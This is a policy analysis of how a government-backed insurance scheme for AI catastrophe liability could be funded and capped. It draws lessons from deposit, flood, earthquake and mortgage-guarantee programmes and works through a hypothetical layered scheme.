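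Bill English, the finance minister, promised that homeowners would still receive their claims in full. He could do so immediately because a 1993 law already obliged the state to cover any shortfall. The state did not have to pay right away because the insurer, EQC, settled claims over many years and reinsurers paid part of them. EQC first called on the state guarantee in late 2018, eight years after the first earthquake. That payment was NZ$50 million, according to Insurance News' *NZ bails out EQC as fund runs dry*, and EQC later said the total had reached NZ$125 million.

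Homeowners are paying to refill the fund. The government trebled the levy in February 2012, from 5 to 15 cents per NZ$100 of cover, costing the average household about NZ$138 a year. interest.co.nz's *Compulsory Earthquake Commission levy to treble from February* describes this as the first step in a 30-year plan. The levy rose again to 20 cents in November 2017. Even then, the government hoped to build the fund to only NZ$1.75 billion within ten years, according to Insurance News' *NZ raises EQC premium after funds depleted*. That is less than a third of what the fund held in 2010, and just enough to cover the losses it must pay in a disaster before reinsurance begins.

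Ten years was also the optimistic forecast, because it assumed no further disasters. Asia Insurance Review's *New Zealand* (2018) reports that officials told the incoming minister refilling the fund could take about 30 years, allowing for new disasters. A plan to refill an AI insurance fund within ten years would also be optimistic if it assumed no new disasters.

The guarantee has also made refilling less urgent. The levy is now 16 cents, though it applies to up to twice as much cover per home. In the Natural Hazards Commission's funding statement, the responsible minister acknowledges that this rate is too low to cover long-term costs but keeps it, partly because the state must lend or give the insurer money if a disaster exhausts the fund.

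### What delay cost at FSLIC

The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) insured deposits at American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took in savings and made home loans. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages, and many became insolvent. FSLIC had about $6 billion in reserves, far too little to close them all. Regulators loosened accounting rules and left insolvent thrifts open, hoping that interest rates would fall and make them solvent again.

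The cost of closing failed thrifts rose steeply in the 1980s. Figures in the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* imply that thrifts failing in 1983 cost 3 cents per dollar of their assets, and those failing in 1986 cost 52 cents. In 1988 regulators closed 190 thrifts at an estimated 48 cents per dollar. The total of $46.7 billion was more than all the failures of the previous eight years had cost. Delay in closing thrifts did not cause all of the increase, because falling property prices in Texas and elsewhere ruined many of them in the second half of the decade.

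Delay in closing insolvent thrifts also gave them a reason to take risks. Suppose a thrift owes depositors $100 million and has assets worth $90 million. Closing it today costs the insurer $10 million. If it stays open, it can make risky property loans that are equally likely to leave it with $105 million or $70 million. The owners, who would get nothing if the thrift closed, have an even chance of getting $5 million. The insurer has an even chance of losing $30 million, so its expected cost rises to $15 million. Insolvent thrifts also offered depositors high interest rates to keep cash coming in. Healthy thrifts had to match those rates, which reduced the profits from which they paid premiums.

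Healthy thrifts could also leave the fund. In 1988 the Heritage Foundation's *How to Take Savings and Loans Off the Sick List* warned that thrifts would soon be free to become banks and insure with the FDIC, which charged much less. It also reported estimates that the total bill could reach $64 billion.

The cost turned out to be more than twice that. By the end of 2004 the crisis had cost taxpayers $124 billion directly, and healthy thrifts and banks had paid about $30 billion more, according to Econlib. Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* counts losses from 1986, the first year in which FSLIC was reported insolvent, but Congress did not abolish FSLIC until 1989. A new agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, then disposed of the failed thrifts. It borrowed up to $63 billion from the Treasury as working capital and repaid it by 1998.

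The same could happen to an AI scheme. Most of its debts would depend on undecided lawsuits, so officials could keep it solvent on paper by assuming that victims would lose. Like the insolvent thrift, a developer whose liabilities exceeded its assets would have little to lose from releasing a risky model that might save the company.

### The flood programme's debt

The National Flood Insurance Program has insured American homes since 1968 and never built a large reserve. For most of its history, it borrowed small sums from the Treasury after bad years and repaid them with interest, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The debt from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was far more than premiums could repay, and Hurricane Sandy added to it in 2012.

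By 2017 the programme had reached its legal borrowing limit of $30.425 billion. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt that October so that the programme could borrow again to pay for Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria. In February 2025 it borrowed another $2 billion after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the programme, acknowledged at the time that the programme could not pay for several catastrophes in one year without outside money. FEMA (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* both give the new debt as $22.525 billion, which leaves $7.9 billion of unused borrowing authority.

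The programme has borrowed about $41 billion since 2005 and repaid $2.82 billion, or 7%. Taxpayers have written off 39%, and the programme still owes the rest.

One reason is that the programme charged too little. EESI reports that GAO found the premiums did not reflect each property's flood risk. Premiums had depended mainly on a house's flood-map zone and its elevation. In October 2021 the programme introduced Risk Rating 2.0, which also uses the distance to water, the kinds of flood that could reach the house and the cost of rebuilding it. But the law limits most yearly increases to 18%, so a household whose premium should double will take five years to reach the full price, and one whose premium should be five times as high will take ten.

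The reform bases premiums on future flood risk but does not reduce the debt. Only current and future policyholders repay it, so somebody who buys a policy today helps to pay for Katrina. At a rate of 3%, interest on the debt would be about $680 million a year, or 14% of the $4.7 billion the programme had to spend in 2023. A low-risk household can avoid that charge by dropping its cover or buying from a private insurer. If an AI scheme borrowed $20 billion, its customers would have a similar reason to leave, and a new developer that joined would have to help repay the debt from a catastrophe that happened before it existed.

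The programme also depends on Congress to renew it. In March testimony, the Congressional Research Service (2026) counted 35 short-term renewals since the end of fiscal 2017. The programme's authority lapsed for 43 days in October and November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Happens If the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Lapses?*, the programme's borrowing limit falls to $1 billion during a lapse. Because it already owes far more than that, it can then pay claims only from its cash and incoming premiums.

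### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee that investors are paid if borrowers default. They were private companies chartered by Congress, and investors assumed that the government would not let them fail. In mid-2008 they had about $84 billion of capital for more than $5 trillion of mortgages, or less than 2%. As house prices fell, their regulator took control of both companies through conservatorship on 6 September 2008. The next day, the Treasury agreed to support them.

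Whenever Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's debts exceeded its assets, the Treasury filled the gap with cash. In exchange, it received a larger claim as a holder of senior preferred stock, which is paid before ordinary shares and has no fixed repayment date. Because the cash was not a loan, it restored the companies' net worth, which the flood programme's loans could not do for that programme. The two companies drew about $191 billion. In return, the Treasury received a 10% yearly dividend and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares at a nominal price until September 2028, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). The agreements also provided for a regular fee from 2010, according to the companies' regulator, the FHFA, but the Treasury never collected it.

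A 10% dividend on $191 billion is $19 billion a year, and for a time the companies drew more from the Treasury to pay it. In August 2012 the Treasury and the regulator replaced the 10% dividend with one equal to each company's entire net worth above a small reserve, which started at $3 billion and was due to shrink to zero. The companies had just returned to profit, so almost all of their earnings went to the government. They had paid about $301 billion by 2019, when the government let them start keeping their profits.

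However, the payments did not reduce the Treasury's claim, because they counted as dividends, not repayment. The claim has since grown as the companies have rebuilt their capital, and it now exceeds $300 billion. In January 2025 the FHFA (2025) and the Treasury amended the agreements again, partly to clarify that the companies must meet the regulator's capital requirements.

Shareholders argue that the companies have repaid the government and that the 2012 change took profits that belonged to them. The government can reply that taxpayers carried the risk when nobody else would, and that the change stopped the companies borrowing from the Treasury to pay the Treasury. Shareholders took one case to the U.S. Supreme Court (2020), which in 2021 rejected their claim that the regulator had exceeded its powers. In a separate case in 2023, a jury awarded shareholders $612 million for breach of contract.

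The dispute still affects the companies' value. In mid-2025, investors priced them at only about three times their yearly earnings, according to *A Matter of Facts* (2025), a post on Howard on Mortgage Finance, the blog of a former Fannie Mae finance chief. He attributes the low price to uncertainty about the Treasury's stake, the companies' future relationship with the government and how much capital they will have to hold. Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Future of Housing Finance* reports that the companies together guarantee $6.6 trillion of mortgage securities, about half of American mortgage debt. The FHA's 2013 draw on the Treasury caused no comparable fight, because the law already allowed it and the agency had no shareholders.

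### The cases side by side

| Scheme | Before the loss | Size of the loss | How it raised cash | Who finally paid | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC, 2008–09 | $52.8 billion | Balance fell by $73.7 billion | Higher premiums, a $5.5 billion levy, $45.7 billion of premiums in advance | Banks | About 2 years to a positive balance, 8 to the legal minimum |
| FDIC, 2023 | About $128 billion | About $35 billion | Its own fund, then a levy | Banks | About 3 years to collect the levy |
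| New Zealand | NZ$6 billion | More than NZ$9.5 billion paid by 2017 | Fund, reinsurance, state guarantee | Homeowners, reinsurers and, for a small part, taxpayers | Up to 30 years, by a forecast of 2017 |
| FSLIC | About $6 billion | More than $150 billion | Premiums, bonds, public money | Mostly taxpayers | Never; abolished in 1989 |
| Flood programme | Almost no reserve | About $41 billion borrowed since 2005 | Treasury loans | Taxpayers $16 billion so far; policyholders owe the rest | Still in debt after 21 years |
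| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | $84 billion of capital | $191 billion of Treasury support | Preferred stock sold to the Treasury | The companies paid $301 billion, but the Treasury still has its claim | Unsettled after 18 years |

No scheme refused to pay people who already had valid claims. For governments, cutting cover has been the least acceptable option.

The levies on banks worked because thousands of solvent banks shared them, the FDIC acted soon after the losses appeared, and the law already let it charge the banks. These conditions overlap, and they are drawn from only a few cases. Still, FSLIC lacked the first two, and the flood programme can charge many households but cannot raise its prices quickly. A levy on AI developers would have trouble meeting any of these conditions.

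### Few payers, who may leave

In 2009, 140 of the about 8,000 banks insured by the FDIC failed. That was less than 2%, so each failure added very little to the other banks' bills. If a fund covered only five AI developers, each failure would raise the others' bills sharply, as it would in an uncapped industry layer.

Collecting premiums in advance helps refill a fund only when the premiums are large compared with the shortfall. It was the FDIC's most effective measure, raising $45.7 billion from 13 quarters of bank premiums, or 87% of what the fund had held before the crisis. The AI scheme would raise only $650 million from 13 quarters of premiums, or 3% of the $20 billion it needs, if it charged the expected loss of $200 million a year. It could raise $5.6 billion if it charged the $1.72 billion a year that private investors would want at a tail index of 1.2.

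A bank can hardly do business without deposit insurance, and a New Zealand homeowner who buys house insurance cannot avoid the earthquake levy. An AI developer could avoid a levy by no longer building the kind of model it covers, or by moving its training abroad, much as FSLIC's members could join a cheaper insurer.

The government could close part of this gap by basing each developer's share on its size before the catastrophe. In 2023 the FDIC charged banks on the uninsured deposits they had held at the end of the previous year, so a bank could not reduce its charge by shrinking after the failures. A developer that left the country would still owe its share, but the government would have to collect it from whatever assets the developer had left behind.

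Another remedy is to charge customers as well as developers, as New Zealand and the American terrorism programme do. If businesses and consumers in the country spent $300 billion a year on AI services, a 1% surcharge would raise $3 billion a year, enough to pay off a $20 billion debt in about eight years at 4% interest. Many customers would share the charge, and most of them would be solvent. But spending on AI could fall sharply after a catastrophe, and developers would have less reason to watch one another if their customers shared the charge.

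### Losses that take years to count

The FDIC collected its advance premiums three months after the balance fell below zero. It could move quickly because it estimated losses before banks failed, using its examiners' list of weak banks and the losses from earlier failures. The law also required it to write a plan for restoring the fund as soon as the ratio dropped below 1.15%, which happened more than a year before the fund ran out.

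Losses from an AI catastrophe could take much longer to measure than New Zealand's. Courts would have to decide who was responsible, and victims might discover their losses late. New Zealand's insurer knew which houses it covered and could inspect the damage, but its estimate of the losses rose by NZ$3.6 billion in a single revision. If the AI scheme waited for final judgments before collecting the levy, some of the developers that owed it might no longer exist.

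In 2023 the FDIC levied banks before it knew its final losses. It billed them for an estimate, revised the estimate as it sold the failed banks' assets, and lowered the last payment to match. An AI scheme could also send a provisional bill within months and adjust it later, if the law allowed refunds. The adjustment would be far larger than the FDIC's, which was less than 2% of the levy.

Charging quickly would also mean that developers owed the most when investors were least willing to fund them, as banks did in 2009. A government could instead lend the scheme the cash on the first day and collect the levy over several years. The loan would then cover only the delay in collecting the levy, as the FDIC's loans did in the early 1990s. The FDIC owed the Treasury's Federal Financing Bank up to $15 billion and repaid it within about two years of first borrowing.

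### Powers written before the loss

A government can prepare for this condition more easily than for the others, because this requires only a law. The law could set the trigger for a levy, the formula for each developer's share, the most any developer can owe in a year and in total, and the date on which the government measures each developer's size. The rules for the nuclear industry's retrospective premiums already set most of these terms. If the state buys shares in the scheme or in a failing developer, the law should also define when the state has been repaid, which the agreements with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not.

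But a law can also prevent a fund from recovering. Congress stopped the FDIC from charging most banks premiums during a prosperous decade, and it still limits how fast flood premiums can rise. The people who pay tend to seek such rules, and AI developers would be better placed than homeowners to get them. There would be only a handful of developers, each with billions at stake, and the government might depend on their models for defence. Even if everyone had accepted a levy in advance, developers could still ask to postpone it when it fell due.

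If the levy has a yearly limit, the first condition matters even when the other two hold. Suppose the law lets the scheme charge each surviving developer up to $1 billion a year for ten years. Four survivors could repay a loan of $32 billion at 4% interest. Together with the $10 billion fund, the loan would cover a catastrophe of about $42 billion. In example B, between 1% and 12% of catastrophes would exceed that amount, depending on the tail index. If only two developers could pay, the scheme could cover only about $26 billion, and between 4% and 19% would exceed it.

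## The taxpayer guarantee and its limits

Even a well-designed levy would leave some losses unpaid, and only the state could cover them. How much victims recovered would then depend on what the state had promised beforehand.

### Five kinds of promise

Suppose again that a scheme with $10 billion faces a $30 billion catastrophe. One victim is a hospital group with a valid claim for $3 million. If the state does nothing, the scheme can pay it $1 million.

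| State's commitment | Existing example | What the hospital group gets |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited guarantee | New Zealand's earthquake insurer | $3 million |
| Guarantee capped at $10 billion | US terrorism programme (with a much higher cap) | $2 million |
| Loan to the scheme | US flood programme | $3 million, if the loan covers the whole $20 billion gap |
| Payment subject to a later vote | US promise on rocket launches | $1 million, and up to $2 million more if legislators agree |
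| Unwritten expectation of rescue | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008 | $1 million, and no right to more |

The loan is as good as a guarantee for this hospital group, but the victims of the next catastrophe would depend on a scheme already $20 billion in debt.

The promise of a vote is harder to value. If the hospital group sees a 70% chance that legislators will pay the rest after three years, the extra $2 million is worth about $1.2 million today at 4% interest. Its claim then has an expected value of $2.2 million, slightly more than under the capped guarantee. But a hospital that could not survive three years without the money would prefer the certain $2 million. An unwritten expectation is worth less than a promised vote, because legislators have not even committed to consider paying.

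Even a written promise to pay can take years to enforce. Under the Affordable Care Act, the US government agreed to share the losses of health insurers that sold policies on the new public exchanges from 2014 to 2016. Congress later barred the health department from using its general funds for these payments, and the insurers initially received about an eighth of what they were due for the first year. They sued, and in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* that the government owed the full amount, about $12 billion. Several small insurers had closed by then. The insurers won because Congress had written that the government "shall pay". If it had made the payments subject to a later vote, they would probably have lost.

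### Why a state might not charge for risk

Most of the private premium in example B pays investors for putting their capital at risk. In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government can leave this charge out. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes their conclusion that, when the public bears the risk of a public investment, "the total cost of risk bearing is insignificant". Their argument depends on dividing each project's gains or losses among so many people that nobody's share matters much, not on the government having many projects whose gains and losses offset each other.

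If a catastrophe with a 1% annual chance cost the state $85 billion, its full layer in the hypothetical scheme, each of 150 million taxpayers would owe $567, an expected cost of $5.67 a year. If an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the income, a taxpayer with $60,000 to spend would pay only about 5 cents a year more than the expected cost to avoid the risk. Together, the 150 million taxpayers would want about $8 million a year for bearing the risk, on top of the expected cost of $850 million. If 15 million people shared the same bill, each would owe $5,667 and pay about 10% more than the expected cost to avoid the risk.

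A textbook chapter, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem*, gives a short proof. Each of *N* identical people has income *A*, which may vary, and receives a share *s* = 1/*N* of a project's return. The return is an average *m* plus a fluctuation *X* that averages zero. Each person's expected utility is

*W*(*s*) = E[*U*(*A* + *s*(*m* + *X*))]

For a very small share, the effect of the project on that person depends on

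*W*′(0) = *m* E[*U*′(*A*)] + E[*U*′(*A*)*X*]

*U*′(*A*) is the value of an extra dollar to someone with income *A*, and it is higher for poorer people. If *X* is independent of *A*, the second term is zero, and only the average return matters. The theorem therefore requires the project's result to be independent of national income and each person's share to be tiny.

### Why an AI catastrophe breaks the conditions

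An AI catastrophe would raise taxes at a time when incomes were falling, so the second term would not be zero. Adding more taxpayers would not help, because they would all be poorer at once. With the same assumptions as before, the yearly cost to taxpayers of bearing the $85 billion risk would depend on how far incomes fell:

| Fall in everyone's income in the catastrophe | Yearly cost of bearing the risk |
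|---|---|
| None | $850 million |
| 2% | $885 million |
| 10% | $1.05 billion |
| 30% | $1.72 billion |

A loss of $3 trillion, in line with the best-known estimate for a US AI disaster, is about 2% of five years of output. At that scale, the failure of the first condition adds only about 4% to the cost. The failure matters much more if the catastrophe also makes share prices collapse. A resolution submitted to the House by Representative Greg Casar (2026) puts the combined value of ten or fewer AI-related companies at more than $27 trillion, over 80% of a year's US output. If they lost 40% of their value, shareholders would lose about $11 trillion, and the government would collect much less tax on capital gains.

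The condition that each person's share must be tiny is also doubtful. Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), point out that each person's share does not shrink if a project has to grow with the population, as an electricity grid does. AI losses would probably grow the same way, because a country with twice as many taxpayers has about twice as many people and businesses for a faulty model to harm. Foldes and Rees also object that some costs always fall on small groups. Arrow and Lind avoided this by assuming that the government compensates every loss. A capped scheme would not meet that assumption, because a family whose claim arrived after the money ran out would bear its own loss.

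Foldes and Rees add that governments have to pay for bad results by raising taxes or cutting spending, and either can make a project's effect on a person depend on that person's income. They conclude that the theorem applies only in "extremely restricted" circumstances. Deborah Lucas, a finance economist who rejects the theorem, stresses that sharing a risk cannot remove the part that affects a whole society, and that market prices reflect how much people dislike that part.

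Neither answer gives a clear premium for an AI scheme. In the earlier budget example, private investors wanted three times the expected cost. Under the assumptions used here, taxpayers should want that much only if a catastrophe cut incomes by about 43%. But if they disliked losses as strongly as some economists infer from share prices, a fall of about 11% would be enough. A state can therefore justify charging less than private investors would, as long as it still accounts for the risk.

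Even when the theorem fails, the state keeps the advantage of being able to spread a bill over time. If it borrowed $85 billion at 3% and repaid it over 30 years, each of the 150 million taxpayers would owe about $29 a year. Private contracts cannot do as much when everyone loses at once. In a model by the legal economist Steven Shavell, people who all face the same flood cannot insure one another, because nobody is left unharmed to pay. A government could still postpone spending on roads or parks and give the money to the victims.

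### Losses no state could pay

Removing the $100 billion cap would look affordable in most years, but an extreme loss could exceed what the government can pay. In example B, raising the cap to $3 trillion would add $2 million a year to the expected cost if the tail index is 2, $68 million if it is 1.2 and $170 million if it is 1. The US government borrowed about $3 trillion in the 2020 fiscal year, so it could probably cover a loss of that size. But a guarantee with no limit would also cover losses of $30 trillion, at a time when tax revenue was collapsing. The government would then have to break its promise or let inflation reduce what the payments could buy. Smaller countries would reach that point at much smaller losses, since $85 billion is about 0.3% of US annual output but about a third of New Zealand's.

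A taxpayer guarantee cannot cover the most extreme harms. Trout, who proposes that governments indemnify developers for uninsurable risks, concedes in a footnote that governments could not pay for existential harms either. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law similarly expect insurance to become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on a civilisational scale.

Trout's fee would still discourage risky training runs, but for these risks it would work as a tax, and setting it would be close to impossible. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. If the annual chance of that loss were one in 10,000, the fair fee would be $340 billion a year, and few if any developers could stay in business. If it were one in a million, the fee would be $3.4 billion a year, which the largest developers could pay. Nobody can say which probability is closer to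 the truth.

Trout would spend the fees on preventing disasters through quadratic financing. Developers would choose which safety projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many backers. The total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. A developer could cheat by splitting its contribution among several subsidiaries, so the scheme would need rules against fraud and collusion.

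### Defining the event

Below that extreme, a guarantee pays quickly only if everyone can tell when it applies. In 2017 malware called NotPetya, which the American and British governments attributed to Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, some of which refused to pay because their policies excluded hostile or warlike acts. A New Jersey court sided with Merck, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in 2023. According to Allen's CSIS paper, the parties settled in January 2024, the day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case, ending a dispute of more than six years.

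To avoid a repeat, Allen wants the law to specify the kind of AI failure it covers, the total loss that triggers it and the official who certifies the event. The kind of failure is hard to define. If criminals used a model to break into thousands of companies, the model might have worked as its developer intended, and lawyers could argue for years over whether it had failed. A law that covered any large loss to which an AI model materially contributed would avoid this argument, though courts would still have to decide what the model contributed.

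The law must also define what counts as one event. Suppose a flaw in one model causes $40 billion of losses over 14 months. Under the hypothetical layers, the state pays $25 billion if this is one event, $10 billion if it is two events of $20 billion, and nothing if it is eight events of $5 billion. The developer, its insurers and the rest of the industry would want the losses counted as one event, while the Treasury would want them counted as eight. After September 11, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought for years over whether the two plane crashes were one event or two, because the policies covered about $3.5 billion per event. An AI law could count all losses from the same flaw within a fixed period as one event.

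Choosing who declares the event means balancing speed against fairness. The US Treasury secretary decides whether an attack counts under the terrorism programme, and no court can review the decision. This prevents a NotPetya-style lawsuit over certification, but it leaves policyholders dependent on one official. According to Lawfare's 2023 essay *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature*, a trade body for corporate risk managers complained in 2015 about the uncertainty that followed the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which the Treasury never certified as terrorism. An official whose decision commits billions of dollars of public money has a reason to delay. A deadline would help, especially if an event that crossed the loss threshold counted automatically unless the official published reasons for refusing.

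### Sharing out a capped fund

Suppose a scheme with a $100 billion limit receives valid claims of $150 billion, $30 billion of it for deaths and injuries and $120 billion for business losses. If the scheme pays claims in the order they arrive, it pays the first $100 billion of claims in full and the rest get nothing. Large companies with lawyers would file first, and people whose illnesses appeared years later would file last.

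Paying every claim at the same rate would give everyone 67 cents on the dollar. Paying for deaths and injuries in full would leave businesses 58 cents. The law would also have to decide where to rank insurers that had already paid some victims and taken over their claims. Putting them last would leave more money for uninsured victims, but insurers would charge more for AI cover.

The scheme fails if it pays too much before it knows the total claims. If it had a $100 billion fund and paid half of every claim at once, and claims eventually reached $250 billion, it would owe $125 billion in first payments alone. Under the Price-Anderson Act, once a federal court finds that claims from a nuclear accident may exceed the liability limit, payments cannot go above 15% of that limit without the court's approval. The court must then approve a plan that sets priorities between types of claim and reserves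 money for injuries not yet discovered. An AI scheme could instead pay 15% of each claim immediately, which would not exhaust the $100 billion fund unless total claims passed $667 billion. But 15% would not keep many small businesses open, so the scheme might offer them loans against their final payment.

### When the promise ends

Trout wants any AI indemnity to expire or to shift more of the risk to private companies over time, so that it does not outlive its purpose. An expiry date forces legislators to review the scheme, but cover stops abruptly if they do not renew it in time. The US terrorism insurance programme lapsed for 12 days after Congress missed the deadline at the end of 2014. It is now due to end on 31 December 2027 unless Congress renews it. In March 2026 the House Financial Services Committee reported a bill to extend it, according to GovInfo's *Committee on Financial Services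 (House)*, an index to the Congressional Record.

The abrupt end of the guarantee is a bigger problem for AI because harm can come long after the decision that caused it. Suppose the guarantee ends in 2030, a developer lets anyone download a model in 2029, and terrorists use it to cause a catastrophe in 2032. If the guarantee covers catastrophes that happen before the end date, the victims get nothing. If it covers models released before that date, they can claim, but developers have a reason to rush out risky models before the guarantee ends.

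A gradual withdrawal avoids much of this. The state could raise the point where its layer begins by $2 billion a year, from $15 billion to $35 billion over ten years. At *a* = 1, this would reduce its expected cost from $95 million to $52 million a year. However, legislators would have to be willing to stop the increases if private cover did not grow to replace the cover the state withdrew.

### The case against a backstop

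The loudest opposition comes from politicians who fear a repeat of the 2008 bank rescues. On 29 October 2026, Casar and Maxine Waters, with 11 other Democrats, introduced their non-binding House resolution, which opposes any rescue of insolvent AI companies, including emergency lending by the Federal Reserve. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) reports that Senator Schiff plans a Senate version rejecting any rescue of companies or investors who made "speculative bets on the AI boom". Senator Bernie Sanders told the companies, "You won't be bailed out — period", according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail* urges Congress to send the same message. These statements will matter more from January, when Democrats take control of both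 chambers with majorities of at least 259 to 173 and 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The resolutions mainly address a financial crash in which developers cannot repay their debts. A scheme that compensated victims and let the developer go bankrupt would be compatible with the House text, but an indemnity that kept the developer solvent by paying its legal bills probably would not. Schiff wants $50 billion of public capital for home insurance through the INSURE Act, so he does not object to public reinsurance in general.

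The Trump administration objects for a different reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee in September 2026 that Congress should not give AI developers "a blank check on liability", and that making them liable for what they build is the best safeguard. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* also describes the requests he was answering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations while companies worked on voluntary standards. OpenAI had earlier supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms.

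Under an indemnity, unlike an exemption, victims can still sue and recover. For a developer, though, a free indemnity above $15 billion has much the same effect as an exemption above that amount, so Bessent's objection applies to any scheme that does not charge for risk. His alternative is also limited, because a developer with $20 billion cannot pay a $60 billion judgment however clearly the law holds it liable. The law is also unclear. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), legal experts say that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough, and few precedents settle whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent does harm.

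The administration may also be less committed to liability than Bessent's testimony suggests. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, write that on 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. They call such measures covert bailouts because companies benefit without receiving public money. Their article is an opinion piece hostile to the administration, but a liability limit would move losses from developers to victims, and the cost would not appear in any budget.

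Abraham and Sharkey think a backstop is unnecessary and expect private AI insurance to mature as cyber insurance did. Allen replies that a cyber breach stays within one organisation's systems, whereas a flaw in a shared model could harm thousands of companies at once. But NotPetya, which he discusses in the same paper, spread from company to company, so the contrast is weaker than he suggests. A better reply is that the cyber market grew large while leaving out the worst cases, which a backstop would cover. Lloyd's, which then wrote about a fifth of cyber insurance premiums worldwide, told US officials that private insurers had "little to no appetite" for infrastructure losses and state-backed attacks.

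The Lawfare essay sets a stricter test for government insurance, based on whether gaps in private cover are stopping economic activity. Such gaps threatened to stop merchant shipping before the First World War and stopped some construction after September 11. No company closed its website because of a cyber exclusion, so the essay concludes that a federal cyber backstop was premature. It predicts that policyholders would benefit from a backstop, because reinsurers could pass their worst risks to the Treasury and insurers could then offer cheaper or larger cover. Taxpayers would bear the cost, or policyholders would repay it through an industry-wide levy.

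AI also fails this test so far. Companies are investing almost $1 trillion in AI in 2026, although OpenAI reportedly has only $300 million of cover for its emerging risks. Allen's claim that uninsurable activities are "effectively prohibited" may prove true of small firms whose customers demand proof of insurance, but it is not true of frontier developers. Their spending does not show that victims would be compensated, however, because a developer can lose no more than it owns. The case for a public scheme for these companies is that it would charge them for the risk they leave to others and compensate victims. Keeping AI investment going is a separate aim that does not require a public scheme.

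### Whether a government could refuse to pay

Against those who oppose bailouts, supporters of a scheme such as Trout argue that governments cannot credibly promise to abandon a critical industry or the victims of a major disaster, so taxpayers already carry the risk without charging for it. Expecting such help gives companies and households less reason to take care or buy insurance, an effect economists call charity hazard.

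The US response to September 11 supports Trout's argument. Eleven days after the attacks, a US law gave airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also limited their liability for the attacks to their insurance cover and set up a compensation fund for victims, which paid about $7 billion. Nobody had promised any of this in advance. Even the House resolution against bailouts calls on Congress to support "all harmed Americans" instead. If a future Congress did so after an AI catastrophe, it would be paying out on a guarantee for which no developer had paid a premium.

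Governments sometimes refuse to rescue failing companies. The US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail in September 2008, although it rescued the insurer AIG a day later and much of the financial system within weeks. A refusal to rescue a company is also more believable than a refusal to help injured people. Helping victims hardly changes a developer's incentives if it still loses everything it owns, but expecting a rescue, or a later cap on its liability like the one Congress gave the airlines, would make it less careful. Opponents of bailouts could therefore accept a guarantee that paid victims only after the developer's shareholders had lost their investment.

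If Congress would probably cover extreme losses anyway, a formal guarantee would cost the state little more than the informal promise it already makes. Suppose that without a formal guarantee there is an 80% chance that Congress would pay the losses between $15 billion and $100 billion. At *a* = 1, the expected cost is $76 million a year, and developers pay none of it. A formal guarantee would raise the cost to $95 million, but the government could charge developers the whole amount. If the chance were only 20%, the formal guarantee would create most of the exposure.

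### Whether an unused backstop is free

Allen says that an untriggered backstop would cost nothing, but a backstop has an expected cost every year, and decades could pass before that became obvious. In example B, the state's layer would have a 90% chance of going 30 years without a payment if *a* is 1, and a 97% chance if *a* is 2. Thirty years without a payment would therefore be weak evidence that the promise had been cheap. If *a* is 1, the average payment would be about $28 billion.

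A backstop can also do harm in years when it pays nothing. Suppose a free guarantee made developers slightly less careful and raised the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 1.1%. At *a* = 1.2 the average catastrophe costs $30 billion, so expected harm would rise by $30 million a year. Private insurers might also offer less cover. Lloyd's asked for a narrow cyber backstop, arguing that private solutions were preferable.

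These costs are modest for a large state, and a premium could cover the expected payouts and discourage carelessness. But if Congress staged the backstop, as Allen proposes, developers would pay nothing and meet no conditions until it took effect. Meanwhile, their lenders could take the half-finished law as a sign that the government intended to help. Congress could avoid this by starting the premiums and safety conditions as soon as it passed the law, even if it had to guess at the first premiums.

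## A hypothetical scheme tested against three losses

Suppose a government sets up a public scheme for AI catastrophes, with layers that follow the nuclear-style structure Trout and colleagues propose. The at-fault developer's private liability cover pays the first $0.5 billion. Five frontier developers then pay the next $14.5 billion through retrospective premiums, and the public scheme pays the next $85 billion. Nobody has promised to pay for losses above $100 billion.

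Catastrophes follow example B with a tail index of 1.2, so there is a 1% chance each year of one that costs at least $5 billion. About 73% of catastrophes would cost less than $15 billion and not reach the public layer. Counting those as zero, the public scheme pays $6.3 billion per catastrophe on average, or $63 million a year. Its capital requirement, the expected shortfall at 99.5%, is $12.7 billion, which costs $760 million a year at a 6% return. Adding the average annual payout gives a premium of $824 million before expenses, or $165 million for each developer.

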